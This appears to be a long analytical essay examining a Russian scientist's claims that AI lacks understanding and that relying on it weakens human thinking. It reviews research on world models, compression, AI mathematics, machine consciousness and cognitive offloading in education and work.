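For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn it proposed was legal, but the street map they reconstructed from its directions contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over other streets. These errors mattered once the city changed, and closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from almost 100% to about two thirds. Chernigovskaya had asked in 2024 whether AI has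 mechanisms for coping with an unstable, changing world, and this network lacked them.

The Othello result counts against her flat statement that models have no picture of the world, but the taxi result supports her warning that good performance can hide a poor picture of the world. Both networks were small and built for the experiments, so neither result settles how good the largest models' pictures of the world are.

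Some scholars would say that these experiments do not show understanding. In *Проблема понимания и искусственный интеллект*, O. P. Kuznetsov of the Academy's Institute of Control Sciences holds that to understand something is to interpret it through one's picture of the world. The Othello experiment fits that definition, but he also thinks that meanings rest on biological and social goals, and that a person forms the picture by acting in an environment. A network trained only on lists of moves has no such goals and has not acted in an environment.

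The linguist Emily Bender, another of SecurityLab's five, argues that using words skillfully does not prove an understanding of their meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns to imitate their messages without having seen anything they talk about. When one islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. A chatbot today would offer sensible advice about the bear. Bender can reply that the octopus had read far less, but the thought experiment was meant to show that reading more would not help.

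Chernigovskaya's better argument is that readers of coherent text automatically assume somebody meant something by it, and supply the meaning themselves. This fits well with her view that meaning arises between two parties, because if only one of them is a person, that person may be supplying all of the meaning.

Anima Anandkumar, who helped build an AI weather-forecasting system, takes the opposite side in the same discussion. She defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to surroundings, and by that definition machines already have it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that intelligence is a single ability. Much of the disagreement is about which abilities should count as intelligence, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

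### Understanding as compression

Citing the philosopher David Chalmers, Chernigovskaya separated thinking from understanding in the August lecture and defined understanding as compression, such as reducing a long text to what it is about. The idea is attractive because somebody who has memorised a table of the planets' positions understands the sky less well than somebody who can work them out from a few laws.

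This definition is awkward for her, though, because the prediction that language models learn is closely related to compression. If a model gives the next word a probability of *p*, a coding program can store that word in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10, so better predictions make shorter files. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) with a model trained mainly on text. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size, while PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 59%. The comparison leaves out the size of the model, which is enormous.

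Models can also compress text in the way she described, since summarising long texts is one of the most common things people ask them to do. They sometimes get the point wrong, as people do. By her own definition, then, they understand a fair amount. She could reply that a real summary has to connect with a picture of the world, but then compression alone would not be enough for understanding.

### The Newton question

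At the Academy, Chernigovskaya asked what people would do if AI began to make discoveries like Isaac Newton's or art like the greatest masters'. In mathematics this is no longer hypothetical. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, reports that by early December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem, was proved with AI in November.

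These results also go beyond rearranging known tricks. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

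Newton had to find the question as well as answer it, and he brought falling objects and the orbits of planets under one law. The Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture had already been stated, and everyone knew what would count as a solution. The technology magazine Computerra reported in November 2026 that Louis Vervoort of HSE University in Moscow considers this kind of unification the main advantage people still have over machines. His example is Einstein's theory of relativity, which removed a conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism.

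Vafa and other colleagues came close to testing this directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted them accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces between them. The formula that best matched its force predictions differed from Newton's law of gravity and changed from one set of simulated solar systems to another, so the network had learned to predict the orbits without learning the physics behind them. However, this was one specialised network in 2025, and the field changes a lot in a year.

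So AI has met Chernigovskaya's test for solving very hard problems, but not yet for founding a new science. She did not say what people should do in either case. In the interview RIA Novosti published a month earlier, she asked about machines that write novels and make films: "Why don't we leave just a little bit for ourselves to do?"

### A tool or a "progeny"

Chernigovskaya ended the Academy talk by saying that if people create a tool, she has no objections and thanks them for it. But if they create a "progeny", she said, they will face a moral and ethical crisis "of unimaginable proportions" once it acquires qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or pain feels.

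She did not explain the crisis, but her remarks on animals in the RIA Novosti interview suggest what she meant. She said that people have moral obligations to animals, and asked whether animals are just biological machines or feel pain and joy. If an AI system could suffer, people would have to ask the same about it, and they might be running millions of copies. Switching one off could then wrong it, and her line from *Taras Bulba*, about a father who gave life and may take it back, would sound much less like a safety measure.

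Qualia and understanding are different. A cow can feel pain without understanding a sentence, and a machine might understand a great deal without feeling anything, so evidence that AI is bad at common sense is not evidence that it cannot suffer. Chernigovskaya sometimes conflates the two. In the September interview she defined consciousness as the ability to reason, evaluate oneself, guess what another person is thinking and act accordingly, though she warned that she might answer differently in two days. Current models meet at least part of that definition. A month later, at the Academy, she equated consciousness with qualia, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine.

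That difficulty was a main theme of the conferences she attended in Dharamsala and Kathmandu. She thought researchers had made progress with methods for studying animals, but she worried about how to interpret the results. An animal cannot describe its sensations, so scientists must rely on its behaviour, and one behaviour can have a hundred explanations. She has no doubt that the higher animals are conscious, but she admits that she cannot prove it.

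Chatbots pose a different problem because they can talk. In RIA Novosti's *Member of the Russian Academy of Sciences assesses possibility* (2024), Anokhin recalled a talk in Kathmandu by Murray Shanahan, a professor in London, who described a conversation in which the chatbot Claude had told him that it had a personality and could think. The human writing used to train such a program contains many descriptions of inner life, so the program could produce such statements whether or not it had one. The psychologist Clara Colombatto told the same conference that about two thirds of the people she had surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to AI. Chernigovskaya was sceptical of the majority view and wanted to repeat the survey in other countries, which would reveal a lot about people but not whether chatbots feel anything.

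Anokhin, who organised both conferences, is more definite than she is. He said at the Moscow conference that "artificial consciousness is achievable", but advised against building it because nobody can predict what it would do. He would prefer AI systems to remain unconscious. On his theory, consciousness requires what he calls a cognitome, a network that holds the individual's experience and whose nodes are themselves teams of neurons spread across the brain. His institute is testing the theory on animals, but the theory is not an established way of telling which machines, if any, are conscious.

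He and Chernigovskaya give similar advice for different reasons, since he stresses what a conscious machine might do and she stresses what people would owe it. In their joint book they equate the brain with the mind, which leaves open whether something other than a brain could do the same job. Chernigovskaya seems willing to consider that possibility. In Nizhny Novgorod she asked whether cognition needs biological matter or could appear without it. The agency reports her answer only as "most likely, yes", which could apply to either half of the question, but she added that there are different kinds of life and that people should be more modest.

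### Whether this conflicts with her fear of losing control

The claim that machines understand nothing is often compatible with the claim that people will be unable to stop them, because control depends on how a system behaves. A computer virus understands nothing, yet some viruses have been very hard to get rid of. The same could be true of a system that lacks felt experience or a human childhood. Chernigovskaya treats the strangeness of machine thinking as a reason for worry. She told RIA Novosti that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had made a move that experts could not explain, and asked whether such programs still follow the logic that people built into them.

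The two claims are in tension when understanding means something practical. A system that could not cope with a changing world, or apply what it knew in a new setting, would be bad at outwitting engineers who wanted to turn it off. If her 2024 list were still accurate on those points, there would be less reason to worry about losing control, but that reassurance weakens as more of the list goes out of date.

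## Her claim that relying on AI weakens thinking

Chernigovskaya also thinks AI can harm the people who rely on it, even if they never lose control of it. In the March 2025 interview, she told St Petersburg University that handing complex mental work to AI "can diminish a person's own creative abilities". She added that if doing so made her lose the ability to think, it would be her own fault.

She fears the same for society. She asked what people will have left to do if they delegate all their brain work to neural networks: "Simply eat hamburgers?" She called letting ChatGPT do everything a dead end. She thinks companies that use AI to get faster results from their staff are short-sighted because they don't ask what will happen in five years.

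### The skills she wants people to keep

Chernigovskaya is happy to give machines large datasets, medical scans and routine work, but she wants people to keep anything that requires high intelligence, creativity or new ideas. Her main example is expert intuition. Leading art historians told her that of course they could tell a Caravaggio from a perfect copy using only their eyes. When she asked how, they replied, "I can just see it." First-class diagnosticians say much the same. She points out that patients still look for a good doctor even though all doctors study the same textbooks.

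Experts who "just see it" are sometimes wrong. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, declared a forgery by Han van Meegeren to be a Vermeer masterpiece. But Chernigovskaya's argument depends more on her claim that experts get their intuition from firsthand experience, not from teachers or books. If she is right, a young radiologist who lets software read the scans may never develop that intuition. This is a problem for her list of exceptions, which includes scans.

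She has also been inconsistent about whether machines have intuition. In 2021 she told a Russian Academy of Education conference that the chess program AlphaZero had a kind of "artificial intuition", because it could lure an opponent into a trap, but by 2025 she was saying that AI had not yet mastered people's finest skills. St Petersburg University's *Preserving humanity in a digital world* reports the 2021 talk, in which she complained that multiplying "digital monsters" surround people, who never turn off their gadgets for long enough to decide what future they want. She also cited surveys in which pupils and students put listening and warmth above knowledge when describing the ideal teacher.

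In her August 2026 lecture, she was especially worried about young people's memory. The Nizhny Novgorod agency's account, "We ought to come to our senses", reports a story she had from Alexander Auzan, the dean of economics at Moscow State University. His strong students can prepare a presentation of 72 slides, but if someone asks about a contradiction between slides 8 and 10, they no longer remember what was on them. She said people now keep their memory in their pockets and see no reason to learn the multiplication table when a device can do the sums. The story is second-hand, and students also forgot their own slides before ChatGPT, but it illustrates her fear well because the students have produced work they do not remember.

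### What the claim assumes

Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Putting an appointment in a calendar is a simple example. For offloading to AI to do the damage Chernigovskaya describes, three things have to be true:

1. Skills fade, or never form, when people do not use them.
2. People give AI the hard parts of their work as well as the routine.
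3. What they gain does not make up for what they lose.

She said the evidence so far was limited but concerning, and cited "several articles in reputable international journals" without naming any. One study that fits her description is *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, which Harsh Kumar and colleagues first posted in 2024. They gave 1,100 people creative tasks and found that AI could help during the tasks but might hinder people when they later worked alone. The best-known study on the subject, a brain-recording experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came out three months after the interview, so she could not have been citing it.

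Research from before chatbots gives the first premise some support. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which people who offloaded more did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test. It also cites a study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. Dahmani and Bohbot retested only 13 of their drivers three years later.

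Calculators are the obvious counterexample. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. In the earlier review, however, regular use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average fourth graders. This suggests that Chernigovskaya is right about the multiplication table for children who are still learning it, but that her claim probably doesn't hold for anyone else.

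### What people can do once the AI is gone

The most direct test is to let people work with AI, take it away and compare them with people who never had it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). While practising mathematics, some pupils could ask the language model GPT-4 for anything, including the answer. Others had a version of it that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had none. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

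Pupils with unrestricted access to AI did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills. If the control group had averaged 60 marks out of 100, those with AI access would have averaged about 50. The version of the AI that gave hints largely removed this loss. The trial covered one subject in one school system, and it showed pupils failing to learn something new, not losing a skill they already had.

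Adults show a similar pattern. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised study by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a smaller study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension.

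In another set of experiments, 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks, and the researchers took an AI assistant away from some of them after about ten minutes. These people then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. Such brief use is very unlikely to have damaged anyone's arithmetic skills. Riva and colleagues suggest that the drop may partly reflect motivation or the need to adjust to the change, and people who have just lost access to help may well feel like giving up.

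### The MIT brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the study often cited in headlines as proof that AI harms the brain. The researchers divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The participants were students from universities around Boston and had 20 minutes to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?", according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025). Each wore an electrode cap that recorded tiny voltage changes, which the researchers used to estimate how strongly different parts of the brain were communicating.

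The students without tools had the strongest brain connectivity and the ChatGPT group the weakest. ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier. After three sessions, 18 of the students came back and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their connectivity rose but stayed below that of students who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers called the possible long-term harm of such help "cognitive debt".

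Somebody who lets a program write an essay has less to do, so less brain activity is to be expected, and weak connectivity is not brain damage. Kosmyna told Scientific American that strong connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can also be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload, and that her study could not show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long run. On the study's website, her team adds that the participants came from a few neighbouring institutions and used only one chatbot.

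Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found more serious problems. They calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance even if the tools made no difference. Kosmyna's paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the last session.

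Stanković and colleagues also point out that students who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those with no tools. If all outside help created cognitive debt, the search-engine users should have done worse. The final session is especially hard to interpret because the students had already written about the topic, and those with the strongest connections had practised writing unaided three times. The study is decent evidence that people remember little of an essay they did not really write, but it provides no evidence about lasting decline.

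### Whether people hand over the hard parts

Chernigovskaya would have little reason to object if people gave AI only routine work. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information for a living, about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

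The result fits her worry, but it relies on people's own reports of their thinking at one point in time. Another possible explanation is that people trust AI most with tasks that need little thought, in which case they are following her advice.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who had the AI write their code did especially badly on the quiz, so at least some people do hand over the part they most need to practise. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, suggests that this could become a cycle in which a student who delegates gets worse at the task, then needs the tool more and practises even less. The cycle is a hypothesis, but the study did find that neither academic seniority nor experience with AI automatically made students more careful. Chernigovskaya says that losing her ability to think would be her own fault. That standard is fair for a professor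 who learned to think long ago, but harsh for a pupil who cannot yet tell which parts of the work matter.

### When AI helps people learn

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor designed to make students do the thinking. In their trial, 194 physics undergraduates each learned one topic from the tutor and another in a class built around active exercises. Half used the tutor first, and half took the class first. The students learned more with the tutor, and in less time, even though active classes usually work better than ordinary lectures. But the trial covered only two lessons in a single course, and the students were tested straight after each.

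Ordinary chatbots can help as well. In an experiment by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes (2026), undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with one did better on tests taken without it, and were still ahead a week later. The gains after a week were larger for students who had asked it to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a study in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors.

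These results do not fit well with a general claim that AI weakens thinking. They fit better with the distinction in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) between AI use that leaves people the mental work needed for learning and AI use that replaces that work. Elena Kazakova, who directs the university's Institute of Pedagogy, made a similar point about computers at the 2021 conference where Chernigovskaya spoke. She said computers improve education only when students take charge of their own learning, and are otherwise entertainment and a waste of time.

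### Lasting decline

Chernigovskaya fears that people will lose abilities permanently, but most experiments are too short to test this. According to Riva and colleagues, the evidence mostly covers periods of minutes to weeks.

The longer studies had different results. Customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for months kept part of their improvement when the system broke down. A three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers found that AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, however, the seniors had most of the benefit, and the juniors showed no average gain or loss.

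The longest record, cited in *PAUSE* (2026), covers ten years and 3.2 million student interactions with an online tutoring system. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. This is closer to what Chernigovskaya fears than any laboratory result. But ChatGPT arrived while schools were still recovering from the pandemic, and researchers cannot fully separate the two effects using logs of this kind.

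The most worrying result comes from a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics began using software to spot growths and some after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. They may have come to depend on the software, or something else may have changed at the clinics. The comparison also cannot show whether any lost skill would return with practice. If the software caused the decline, it did harm in the kind of work where Chernigovskaya says people should welcome AI.

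Some evidence about older technology is more encouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research linking the use of digital technology to a much lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be because healthy people find computers easier to use. Storing numbers in a phone also replaces less thinking than having a chatbot write essays. The paper calls it an open question whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier tools.

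### Creativity and irony

Creativity might decline across a society even if no individual becomes less creative. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. In a later experiment, writers who were rewarded for originality copied fewer of the AI's suggestions and produced more varied texts, though still less varied than texts written without AI. Neither result shows that the writers' own abilities declined.

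The linguist Maxim Krongauz of HSE University in Moscow expects a similar flattening of speech. He said in September 2026 that people adapt to whoever they talk to most, so someone who talks mainly to AI may lose subtext, irony and hidden humour. According to RIA Novosti, he said that a chatbot produces subtext only on request and never generates humour unprompted. People who talk to it may therefore become "more direct, stricter and clearer", which would improve some official letters. In June, the Krasnoyarsk news site Newslab reported his warning that the effect on language would be catastrophic.

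Krongauz's mechanism is plausible, since people do pick up habits of speech from those around them, but he offers no measurements. *PAUSE* cites a 2023 study in which AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more uniformly positive, but this doesn't show whether people begin to speak that way to each other.

### Semenov's extended person

The mathematician Alexei Semenov (2023), in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society"), rejects the idea that an ability counts only if it is in a person's head. He was not responding to Chernigovskaya. In his view, a person's thinking depends on the tools available, and society already deals with what he calls the "extended person". Someone with a mobile phone "knows" hundreds of phone numbers, and others expect that person to call as promised. For Semenov, competence means asking the right question and picking out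 the right answer, wherever it is stored. He spent decades trying to get calculators allowed in the ninth-grade mathematics exam, and succeeded shortly before he finished the article. He also recalls Socrates' prediction that writing would destroy knowledge.

Socrates was right that people would memorise less, and few would now give up books to regain that memory. But picking out the right answer takes knowledge too. Auzan's students had all 72 slides available but could not deal with a contradiction between two of them. Chernigovskaya told her audience in Nizhny Novgorod that AI can already draft legal opinions but sometimes cites things that do not exist, so somebody has to check the drafts. A lawyer who has never written an opinion will probably be bad at checking one.

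Both Semenov and Chernigovskaya draw on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Semenov adopts his idea that new tools change how people think. Chernigovskaya quoted his view that a thought takes shape as it is put into words. If that is true, a student who lets a program find the words skips some of the thinking. This is a better reason for people to keep writing than any she gave in the 2025 interview, though it applies less to someone who drafts a text and then asks a program to correct it.

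In *Общество готовых ответов* ("A Society of Ready-Made Answers"), a column for the newspaper Izvestia, Yury Chekhovich (2026) considers how to make AI amplify human intelligence and support education. The trials with tutors and hints suggest that this is possible. The pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 show what can happen when a school simply provides ready-made answers.

### Her remedy for machine-written dissertations

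Chernigovskaya proposes an oral defence for students who have a language model write their dissertation, with questions that test understanding and not just recall. Russian candidates already defend their dissertations in person, so mostly the questions would change. Auzan's query about slides 8 and 10 is a good model. Researchers use much the same method when they take away the AI and see what people can still do.

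An oral defence takes up examiners' time, however, so a school cannot hold one for every piece of homework. It also comes at the end, when a student who has delegated everything to AI has already missed years of practice. Teachers can act earlier by choosing tools that give hints, or by making pupils notice how much they hand over. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested the second idea in August 2026 with people practising fractions, and found that feedback about their own thinking made them offload less to the AI.
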